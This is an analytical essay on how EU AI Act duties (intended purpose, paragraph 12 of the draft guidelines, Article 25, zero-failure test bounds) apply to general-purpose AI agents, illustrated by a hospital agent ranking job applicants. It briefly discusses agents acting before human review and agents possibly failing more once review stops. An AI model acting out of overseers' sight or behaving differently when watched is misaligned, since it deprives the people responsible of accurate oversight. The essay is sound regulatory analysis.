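# Do compliance frameworks built for narrow classifiers work for general-purpose AI agents?

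## How compliance works for a model with one job, and what an agent changes

An AI compliance framework is a set of duties for organisations that sell or use AI systems, together with the records that let a regulator check the work. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission calls the EU law of that name the world's first comprehensive framework of this kind. The Commission describes the law as risk-based rules for "specific uses of AI" and lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as a high-risk use.

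That example is typical of the AI products on sale when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. A bank bought a model that scored loan applicants, an employer bought one that ranked CVs, and neither model did anything else. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), but the duties for high-risk products kept the older pattern: a stated purpose, a test, documentation, an approval, human review and monitoring. Companies now sell AI agents under the same law. An agent can do many kinds of work, and it carries out actions where the older models only gave a score. A compliance pattern made for a CV ranker may not work for an agent.

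### Two hospitals

A narrow classifier is a model trained for one fixed task, and it turns a defined input into a score, label or recommendation. Suppose a hospital buys one that scores the CVs of applicants for a nursing post, and the personnel department sees the applicants ranked by score. If somebody gives the classifier a holiday request, it returns an error or a meaningless number.

Another hospital buys an office agent. An AI agent is a system that runs on a general-purpose model and plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human involvement. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The hospital's agent reads mail, edits files and books meetings. Staff use it for months to write minutes and fix diary clashes. Then a ward manager asks it to rank the forty people whose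 job applications are in her inbox, and the agent produces the ranking.

Both hospitals now have a ranked list of nurses, but only the classifier had been tested for ranking nurses.

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider and the deployer, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider develops a system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In both examples, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

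### The classifier's path

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and assessment. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Vendors who plan to sell in 2028 are already working towards them.

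The vendor begins by writing down what the classifier is for, which the Act calls its intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Here it might read "ranks CVs of applicants for hospital nursing posts, for trained recruiters who make the decision". Because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, this purpose makes the classifier a high-risk system, subject to the Act's main safety duties. It also determines what the later steps have to show, since the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

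The vendor then tests the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 5,000 old applications, each rated by an experienced hiring panel. It trains the model on 4,000 and keeps the other 1,000 as a fixed test set. If the classifier agrees with the panel on 900 of those, the vendor can expect about one disagreement in ten on new CVs, as long as they resemble the old ones. The vendor can also compare error rates across groups of applicants. Under the Act, the vendor's instructions for use must declare the model's accuracy and the measure used. Gardhouse and colleagues criticize applying these requirements to agents, but regard them as well suited to systems like this, such as credit-scoring models tested under fixed conditions.

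The results go into two sets of documents. The technical documentation describes the product's design, tests and risks for whoever checks it. The instructions for use are for the hospital, so that a recruiter knows what the score means and where it is unreliable. Many developers also publish a model card, which is a short, structured summary of the same information.

Before the product can be sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which predates the July 2026 amendments, the vendor of a recruitment system carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. Among the sensitive uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems can require an outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces what the vendor has to check: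 its quality management system, the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and its design and development process. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the system.

The hospital, as deployer, now takes on the duties listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The central one is to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. In practice a recruiter looks at the ranking, opens the CVs and decides whom to invite, so a bad score does no harm until she relies on it. The vendor must have designed the product so that she can disregard or override a score.

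For as long as the hospital uses the classifier, it monitors the classifier's performance according to the vendor's instructions and keeps the logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the classifier presents a risk even when recruiters use it properly, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that the classifier is involved in the decision. The vendor collects its customers' experience with the product. If the vendor later makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose, the Act treats the change as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment.

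### The product-safety logic

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces this compliance process to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product safety, which covers more than 70 laws on goods such as toys, medical devices, radio equipment and pressure vessels. The AI Act took most of its vocabulary from that framework, including "provider", "conformity assessment" and "substantial modification".

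The method makes sense for a product like a pressure vessel. The manufacturer states the pressure the vessel can take, tests it, marks it and sells a thousand copies. The test result holds in a customer's boiler room because the steel there is the same as the steel on the test bench. Splitting the duties also makes sense, since the manufacturer knows the design and the customer knows the boiler room. But the method presupposes, as Nannini and colleagues put it, that one can determine the properties that matter for compliance when the product goes on the market.

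For the classifier, that condition comes down to four assumptions:

- Somebody knows the use in advance. Otherwise the vendor cannot write a meaningful purpose statement.
- The product stays the same, so that an approval in March still describes what the hospital runs in October.
- A correct answer exists. Without one, the vendor has nothing to compare the test results with.
- A person stands between the output and its effect, and can catch an error before it reaches an applicant.

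The classifier does not fully meet all of these assumptions. The "correct answers" in its test set are a hiring panel's past judgments, which can be biased. A tired recruiter may invite the top ten candidates without opening their CVs. Still, the assumptions hold well enough for each step to produce useful evidence.

### What the office agent breaks

The assumption about use fails completely for the office agent. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do, and two of these closely match the hospital's case. A personal assistant that drafts replies and schedules meetings mainly has to meet the Act's transparency duties, alongside data-protection law. An agent that screens and ranks CVs is high-risk and has to go through the whole path above, even though it may use identical technology. The hospital's agent moved from the first category to the second because a manager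 typed one sentence. Nobody bought or installed anything, and the vendor had no occasion to reconsider its purpose statement.

It is less clear whether the product stays the same. The underlying model may not have changed since purchase, but Gardhouse and colleagues stress that what an agent does, and therefore what risk it poses, depends on its tools, permissions and environment. If an administrator connects the agent to the personnel database, its possible effects change a good deal, even though the vendor has not touched it. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps in a row can proceed in up to *kⁿ* ways. With ten tools and five steps, that is up to 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences. Most would never occur in a hospital office, but there are still too many possible sequences to test them all in advance, so testers would have to choose a sensible sample.

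A correct answer exists for some of the agent's work. Ranking nurses is one of the easier cases, because the vendor could run the agent on the same 1,000 CVs and count its disagreements with the panel, as it would for the classifier. "Sort out my inbox" is harder, because two competent secretaries would do it differently. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, where no single allocation is clearly right. A vendor who does not know what tasks the agent will be given cannot know how often the assumption of a correct answer will fail.

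An agent tends to remove the person between output and effect, because the hospital bought it largely to cut out routine human steps. If the manager had written "rank these and invite the best eight", the agent could have sent the invitations before anyone read the ranking, and an email is hard to take back. The Act's oversight article requires a system that people can follow, override and stop. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assumes people can understand the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. But a customer can at least partly restore the human step. Nannini and colleagues recommend confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, and limits on autonomous action that the deployer can adjust. If the agent may draft invitations but not send them, the manager is in roughly the same position as the recruiter, except that she has no tested error rate to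 rely on.

### When a compliance tool transfers

The assumptions fail to different degrees, so it is better to assess each compliance tool separately. A tool built for classifiers also works for agents if an organisation can complete it for an agent, its evidence still supports the claims people base on it, and the duty it imposes falls on someone able to act.

The purpose statement shows why completing a form is not enough. The office agent's vendor can complete it by writing "assists staff with office work." A purpose statement is usually evidence that the vendor has considered the risks of what the customer will do with the product, but this one gives no reason to believe that the vendor has considered the ranking of nurses. This is arguably the worst way for a tool to fail, because a completed form that no longer means anything looks just like compliance, whereas everyone would notice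 if nobody could fill it in.

The test about duty matters more for agents because more companies are involved. The classifier has a vendor and a hospital. The office agent usually adds a third party, the developer of the general-purpose model, and often a fourth and fifth that run the calendar service or the document store. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided among these companies. The model developer has the technical expertise but cannot foresee every risk that arises once a vendor combines the model with particular tools. The hospital knows the setting but knows little about the model. The companies that supply the tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so its main duties do not apply to them.

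A deployer also counts as a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the hospital made ranking applicants a regular job for its office agent, it could become responsible for the conformity assessment of a product it did not build. The July 2026 amendments soften this by requiring the original provider to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for a high-risk use. A vendor of office software has a strong reason to specify this, and the hospital would then be responsible for an assessment it lacked the means to carry out.

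### Two readings of the AI Act

There are two main positions on how well the Act works for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it rests on tacit assumptions that a system is bounded at deployment, stable in risk and clear in its roles, and that these assumptions become unreliable when a system acts and adapts on its own. They conclude that the problem is "regulatory fit", not whether the Act covers agents. Their detailed analysis covers only high-risk agents that also run on one of the most advanced models, so the office agent would fall outside it when handling only minutes and diaries. This limit does little to weaken their argument, since one of their complaints is that an agent can take on riskier work without coming under stricter duties.

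The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its AI Act help desk, that the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the corresponding rules therefore apply. It also calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, took the same position in April 2026, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

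Nannini and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act covers agents. Its definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy, possible adaptiveness after deployment, and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent has all of these. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. They also see a mismatch between a product law built around separate events, such as a sale or an update, and a system that adapts continuously, which they describe as the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

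Nobody here disputes that the Act applies to the office agent, but they disagree about how to address the gaps. Nannini and colleagues treat the gaps mostly as engineering work for providers, starting with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it touches and whom it affects, though they also want standards and some rules revised. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that refining the present rules will be enough. They want regulators with more technical expertise and capacity, and they look to other bodies of law, such as contract, tort and financial regulation, to govern the settings in which agents work. The Commission's point about definitions does not settle this disagreement. It establishes that the vendor and the hospital have duties, but not whether either would learn anything about the forty nurses in the manager's inbox by carrying out those duties.

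## Intended-use statements

High-risk duties under the AI Act depend on what the provider says a system is for, so the vendor of the hospital's office agent can work out most of its duties from its own product description. Two vendors who sell identical software under different descriptions can therefore face very different amounts of work. This causes little trouble with classifiers, because customers who buy a product described as a CV ranker use it to rank CVs. Customers who buy an agent choose its tasks themselves, and they may choose some that the vendor never described.

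### From a stated purpose to a set of duties

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A sales slide is therefore evidence of that purpose, just like the manual.

The provider compares this purpose with Article 6, which contains two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when that product needs a check by an outside body. The other covers AI intended for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The nurse-ranking classifier falls under employment, which is a broad entry. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32*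 (2026), a law firm's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines on the subject, recruitment runs from first attracting candidates to concluding a contract, including one with a self-employed person.

Under Article 6(3), a provider whose product is on the list can still declare it not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider has to document its reasoning and register the system, and the exemption never covers profiling of people. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives examples from recruitment. Putting CV data into a standard structure, spotting duplicates and planning interviews may qualify, but ranking or scoring candidates typically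 does not.

The office agent can cross this boundary in a single afternoon. The ward manager asks it to remove duplicate applications, then rank the rest, then book interviews with the top eight. The first and third requests look exempt, and the second is high-risk. A classifier's vendor determines whether its product is exempt or high-risk before selling it, but the agent's vendor can't, because the answer depends on what users ask the agent to do.

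The manager's final say is also not enough to take the system out of the high-risk category. Freshfields explain that, in the Commission's view, human involvement alone cannot do this because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human review of systems that are already high-risk. At most, such review can support an argument that the system only does preparatory work.

Article 3(13) of the Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a recruiter might predictably run applications for porters' jobs through the classifier for nurses. The vendor must cover this use in its risk analysis even though it was not intended. This duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk.

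The vendor must therefore meet the full set of high-risk duties if ranking nurses is part of the office agent's intended purpose, but does not have to analyse that use if it is only a foreseeable misuse of a product for minutes and diaries.

The vendor makes this classification itself, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, can check it. If the same company or group makes both the agent and the underlying model, the European Union's 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office responsible for that check instead, with some exceptions. Different authorities could therefore judge two nearly identical brochures.

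### Paragraph 12

For some time, it was unclear how much a provider's description of its agent could affect whether the agent counted as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues, who describe the question as unsettled, write that the description might be enough to avoid high-risk status, or authorities might disregard it and look at how people actually use the product. They worry that systems with a large effect on people's lives could stay outside the Act's core duties.

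Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers systems with many purposes. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after its deadline. Under the draft, an authority would look at everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts and usage policies. If these texts offer the system for a "generality of contexts and functions" without consistently ruling out high-risk uses or limiting what it is for, the Commission deems its intended purpose to include high-risk uses, and the system counts as high-risk. The Commission applies this especially to uses the system can perform and a provider could reasonably expect.

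Under the same paragraph, a provider cannot rely on a statement, for example in its terms of service, that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples or product positioning effectively provide for or promote such uses. It must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

Under this approach, failing to mention a use counts against the vendor. Otherwise, a company that sells an assistant "for any office task" might argue that it had no recruitment purpose because it never mentioned recruitment. The feasibility condition does not narrow the range of uses much, because current agents are competent at most work that consists of reading documents and writing about them. That includes marking exams, assessing benefit claims and judging loan applications, all of which are in Annex III.

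Lawyers differ on how strictly to read the paragraph. Gardhouse and colleagues read it to mean that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across all relevant materials. DLA Piper see a presumption that the provider can rebut, though they warn that this "may set a high bar". Freshfields write only that the intended purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses. The draft uses "will", so the first two readings seem closer to it.

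The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because authorities will probably start from them, and a vendor that classifies its product differently would be wise to keep a record of its reasons. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the May draft is still the text to work from.

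### Three versions of a brochure

Suppose the office agent's vendor is deciding how to describe its product to hospitals. The software is the same under each description, and the wording is invented for this example.

In the first version, the brochure reads: "One assistant for the whole hospital. From the wards to the personnel office, it takes on whatever your staff need." The manual explains how to connect a mailbox, and the contract doesn't restrict what staff may ask for. This is close to the situation in paragraph 12, because the vendor has presented the agent as broadly applicable, excluded no uses, and even mentioned the personnel office. The agent's intended purpose therefore includes ranking applicants, which makes it high-risk before any ward manager uses it. The vendor has to carry out the risk analysis, testing, documentation and conformity assessment, and the hospital has only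 a deployer's duties.

The second version keeps the brochure, but the vendor's lawyers add a sentence to the terms of service: "Customer shall not use the service for any high-risk purpose within the meaning of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689." The website still has a video of a manager turning applications into a shortlist. The result is the same as before, because the exclusion appears only in the terms of service, while the marketing promotes an excluded use. A hospital administrator would also have to know Annex III fairly well to realize that the terms forbid ranking nurses.

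If the vendor took down only the video, the case would be a little closer because nothing would promote recruitment specifically. But the vendor would probably lose on consistency, because the brochure and manual would still omit the exclusion and the promise to do "whatever your staff need" would still contradict it.

In the third version, the vendor rewrites the brochure, manual, contract and on-screen help. The brochure now describes an assistant that "writes minutes, manages diaries and drafts routine letters". All four carry the same plain-language warning not to use the product to assess, rank or select job applicants, staff or patients, and none of the examples involves such a task. The agent's intended purpose now stays outside Annex III, which leaves the vendor mainly with the Act's transparency duties.

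The ward manager can still type her sentence, and the agent may well comply. She would get the same ranking under all three versions, with the same unknown error rate. A vendor could also add a technical block on such requests, but paragraph 12 is about what the vendor writes, and the draft does not require a block for the third version.

### Who sets the purpose

If the manager ranks her forty applicants, someone may be responsible for the ranking as its provider. DLA Piper and a group of AI safety researchers give opposite answers about who that is.

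Organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people can use them for anything. According to DLA Piper, the user, not the general-purpose provider, defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", because the user determines the specific use. On this view, the hospital set the purpose when its manager asked for a ranking, and it may have to take on the provider's duties.

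Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one (a major unforeseen change), or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition expressly includes general-purpose systems and is the one relevant to the hospital.

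Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Boiling the Frog*. The paper mainly tests the safety of agents in office settings, but its legal section covers almost the same case as the ward manager's, in which an employee uses a general-purpose agent to prioritise or filter job applications. They argue that the provider sets the intended purpose through its materials, and that the purpose of a system sold as a general-purpose agent seems to include every use those materials do not consistently forbid. In their view, the employee starts the high-risk task but cannot change the system's intended purpose, so the provider's duties in Articles 9 to 17 fall on the company that supplies the agent.

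DLA Piper's reading does not fit the wording of Article 3(12) well. The definition refers to the use intended "by the provider" and does not mention users. In July 2026, the European Union used similar language in a recital to the amending regulation, describing a safety function as an intended purpose that the provider determines. That recital concerns safety components, but it would be odd if someone other than the provider determined the "intended purpose" elsewhere in the same Act.

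Article 25 offers one way to defend the reading. A hospital that gives the agent a new, high-risk purpose becomes a provider, so its intention then counts as the provider's. But this only works if the system was not already high-risk. Under the first version of the brochure, ranking applicants was part of the purpose from the start, so the hospital changed nothing. DLA Piper in effect concedes this in its discussion of paragraph 12, where it says that general-purpose providers may be unable to disclaim high-risk status through an exclusion in their terms.

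Bisconti and colleagues are right about whose intention counts, but their argument is weaker on the rest of the definition, which refers to a use "as specified" in the provider's information. A brochure that never mentions recruitment does not specify it in the ordinary sense. The best reply is that a broad claim specifies every use it covers, just as the label "all-purpose cleaner" covers cleaning the bathroom sink.

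That reply is reasonable, but some signs suggest that the lawmakers meant something narrower. The Act distinguishes foreseeable misuse from intended purpose, and the Commission repeats the distinction two paragraphs before it uses foreseeability as evidence of purpose. Article 25(1) also presupposes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk.

In 2026, the European Union added a prohibition to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider violates it if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design and capabilities make it a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers probably wouldn't have needed the second condition if "intended purpose" already included whatever a system could foreseeably do.

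Bisconti and colleagues also rely on the Commission's point that human involvement does not alter a system's purpose. Freshfields present that point as being about people who oversee a system's output. It does not obviously cover cases where a person picks a new task for the system.

The two readings mostly apply to different brochures. With the first and second versions, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and Article 25 does not apply. With the third, the vendor did not intend the ranking, and if anyone is the provider of a high-risk system, it is the hospital. The readings conflict over a vendor whose material is broad and does not mention ranking. The wording of Article 3(12) gives that vendor a decent defence, but a court might well be more persuaded by the practical objection that this defence would give the lightest duties to whoever writes the vaguest description.

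Even with the third version, it is doubtful that one typed request changes a system's purpose. If the personnel department issued a procedure under which the agent ranks all applicants, the hospital would clearly have given it a new purpose. A single request from one manager, perhaps against hospital policy, is a much weaker case. If her request does not count, the vendor is not responsible because it excluded the use, and the hospital is not responsible as a provider because it adopted no new purpose. The nurses would then have been ranked by a system that no provider had to test for that use. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

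### What the first vendor owes the new provider

Under Article 25(2), if the hospital becomes a provider, the original vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system but must still help the hospital meet the Act's requirements.

The 2024 text already contained this duty in general terms. In July 2026, the European Union added the specific duties on documentation, known failures and test access, and made breaches of them punishable by fines in the Act's middle band, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

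This would help the hospital. It could learn, for example, that the agent tends to lose track of long attachments, and it could run old applications through a test account before letting anyone rely on a ranking.

But the 2026 text keeps the original exception for vendors that have clearly ruled out high-risk adaptation. The vendor of the third brochure rules it out on every page, which keeps its product out of the high-risk category and also means the vendor doesn't have to help a customer that puts the product in that category anyway.

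Read literally, the exception cancels all of Article 25(2), including the rule that the original vendor stops being the provider. A vendor that forbids high-risk changes would then remain a provider alongside the hospital. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because the rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, but a hospital's lawyer might argue for the literal reading.

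Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because without one any customer could impose costs on any vendor by misusing its product. A small company that makes a diary assistant should not have to open it for testing because a customer uses it to hire surgeons. But the exception applies equally to a large vendor that knows from its support tickets that customers use its product to rank applicants every day.

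### Catching every assistant, or none

Paragraph 12 could in principle apply to almost every general assistant on the market. A vendor that keeps the first brochure would need evidence for each Annex III use it has left open. It would have to find test data and declare an accuracy figure separately for hiring nurses, marking school exams and assessing creditworthiness, even if most of its customers only use the assistant to reschedule meetings. That would be a lot of work on uses that may never occur, and the burden would be heaviest for small companies.

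I doubt many vendors would do this, because excluding a use costs far less than producing the evidence to support it.

Many providers, as DLA Piper notes, advertise their products for personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public decision-making. They would have to give up those sales or do the required testing. Other providers could quickly change their brochures to exclude these uses, so the risk that the rules would cover every assistant is probably smaller than it looks and would not last long.

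The loophole is the more serious risk. If most vendors adopt careful exclusions, customers get a plain warning against ranking applicants, which is more useful than no warning, but nobody gets any evidence about how well the agent ranks them. Responsibility moves to hospitals, schools and small employers, which have the least ability to test a model. Gardhouse and colleagues cite cases in the US where software providers shifted risk management onto end-users, and they warn that doing so can undermine risk management when the people responsible have little practical control.

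The new prohibition on sexual images suggests another way to divide responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider must provide reasonable safeguards against a foreseeable outcome, whatever intended use it states, and the deployer is responsible only for using the system for the forbidden purpose. A similar rule for recruitment would at least stop vendors from relying on warnings they know customers ignore, but it would be harder to apply. A request for a sexual image of a real person is fairly easy to recognise, while ranking applicants looks a lot like sorting mail by importance and is lawful if somebody has done the required testing.

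### When the duties start

The postponement of the high-risk rules also covers Articles 6 and 25. The European Union published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. It moved the start of the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The missing technical standards are being developed slowly. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had just been published and that the rest were still in development.

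Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system meets the date condition if the vendor lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model before then. A classifier that never changes could benefit from this rule for years. An agent might not, because its vendor will want to replace the underlying model as better ones appear, and it would be hard to argue that this leaves the design unchanged.

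Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for a state-run hospital. Whether this deadline applies also depends on what the provider intended.

### Intended use in medicine

American medical device law has relied on the same idea for much longer. If a maker intends its software to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, the software is a device and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The same thermometer is a device if it is intended for patients but not if it is intended for soup.

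Under the FDA's rule, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The agency can infer this intent from the company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it. That is a wider range of evidence than the documents in Article 3(12). But if a device is lawfully marketed, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely because the maker knows that doctors use the device that way.

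Congress added an exemption in 2016 for some software that supports doctors' decisions. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. In guidance from 2022, the FDA treated advice for time-critical emergencies as outside the exemption because doctors would not have time for this review.

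General chatbots fit badly into this scheme. Their makers sell them for writing, coding and answering questions, and can say that they intend no medical use. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether they could get GPT-4 and Llama 3 to give the kind of advice that would make software a medical device. Both models readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios, although the FDA had authorised neither for clinical decision support.

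The study shows that the models could give such advice when researchers tried to elicit it. It does not measure how often doctors ask for it or how often it is wrong, and both models are now old. But newer models are more capable, so the finding is unlikely to have weakened. A doctor at the hospital could ask the office agent which drug to give a patient in septic shock and receive a specific answer. A test based only on the vendor's stated purpose would still classify the agent as a tool for minutes and diaries.

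## What a fixed test set can prove

A vendor whose brochure doesn't rule out a high-risk use has to show how well its product performs in that use, usually with a fixed test set. The nurse-ranking classifier disagreed with the hiring panel on 100 of the 1,000 CVs in its set, so its true error rate for similar applicants is probably between about 8% and 12%. The office agent's vendor can also run a test, and may well get a better score, but how useful that score is depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the ones customers will give the agent.

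### No failures in 3,000 tests

An agent that completes every task in its test could still have a true failure rate above zero, because the test may have been too short for a rare failure to appear.

Surgeons had the same problem in the 1990s, when some of them reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues reminded them of a rule that the statistician Hanley described in 1983. If nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/*n*.

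The derivation is short. If each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the agent failed more often than that, it would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

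A short series without failures proves very little. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controls for agents, applies the exact formula to a policy of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. The agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

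The bound also depends on somebody noticing the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If a grader catches only half of an agent's failures, the bound doubles, to 0.2% for 3,000 tests. A grader can easily miss an agent's failures, for example by reading only its final message, "meeting booked", when it booked the wrong room.

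Independence is also hard to achieve. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected results of zero or nearly zero that AI developers reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts in its Gemini report, depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can simply replace *n* in the formula. If a vendor runs 100 tasks 30 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which give a bound of 3%.

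A reported 0% with no denominator is worse, because the reader can't calculate any bound and the developer may have rounded a small number down. The paper covers only one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### Fifty kinds of task

The classifier's 3,000 CVs all test the same task. The office agent's vendor might have to spread 3,000 tests over 50 kinds of task, such as writing minutes, fixing diary clashes, checking travel claims and ranking applicants. That leaves 60 tests for each kind, which gives a bound of 3/60, or 5%, for each.

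The overall bound of 0.1% still holds for a customer whose work has the same mix as the test. But if rankings are one-fiftieth of the work, getting 5% of them wrong would add only 0.1 percentage points to the agent's overall failure rate. A personnel department that used the agent almost entirely for rankings would see it fail about one time in twenty. To establish the 0.1% bound separately for all 50 kinds of work, the vendor would need 150,000 tests with no failures.

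People who monitor drug safety already split their evidence this way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can apply the same rule to subgroups defined by age or gender. An agent's vendor first has to decide what the subgroups are. Ranking nurses and ranking surgeons, for example, might be one kind of task or two. Broad categories may hide a weakness, but narrow ones will contain only a few tests each.

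One objection is that the 5% bound leaves out everything the vendor knows apart from those 60 tests. An agent that has handled 49 other kinds of office work without a failure probably doesn't fail one time in twenty at the fiftieth. For such cases, Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with prior knowledge. They warn that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. Even if one starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the Bayesian estimate after ten clean runs is an 8.3% chance that the eleventh fails, far below the 25.9% bound.

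This is a good argument when performance on one task predicts performance on another. Gardhouse and colleagues call agents' performance "jagged", because an agent can match or exceed people at some tasks and fail badly at others. Their example is an agent from Anthropic that ran an office vending machine. A later version did much better in the company's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. A vendor that pools its results across tasks should therefore have to publish the results for each kind of task and explain why it expects performance on one kind to carry over to another.

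### Uses nobody tested

So far, every task that customers give the agent belongs to a kind the vendor has tested. Suppose instead that a share *u* of actual use belongs to kinds nobody tested. In the worst case the agent fails at all of it, and the bound becomes:

(1 − *u*)(3/*n*) + *u*

With 3,000 clean tests and 5% untested use, the bound is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. More tests of the same tasks hardly lower it. After three million clean tests, it would still be 5.0%.

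No one expects an agent to fail at every untested task, so the vendor might assume a failure rate of at most 10% on those tasks, which would reduce the overall bound to about 0.6%. But most of that 0.6% would come from the vendor's assumption, and a customer who reads the figure in the manual would probably think the vendor had measured it.

The classifier also has some untested use, for example when a recruiter gives it applications for porters' jobs, but its vendor can list most such cases in advance. The agent's vendor doesn't know *u* before customers start using it, and *u* can grow as they find new things to ask for. The vendor can reduce *u* by taking test tasks from the logs of customers who consent, or by making the agent refuse kinds of work it hasn't been tested on. A warning in the manual reduces *u* only as far as staff obey it.

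People may also watch an agent more closely in tests than in actual use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that clean approvals measure how often an agent fails under review, while the operator wants to know how often it will fail once review stops.

### Long tasks and repeated tasks

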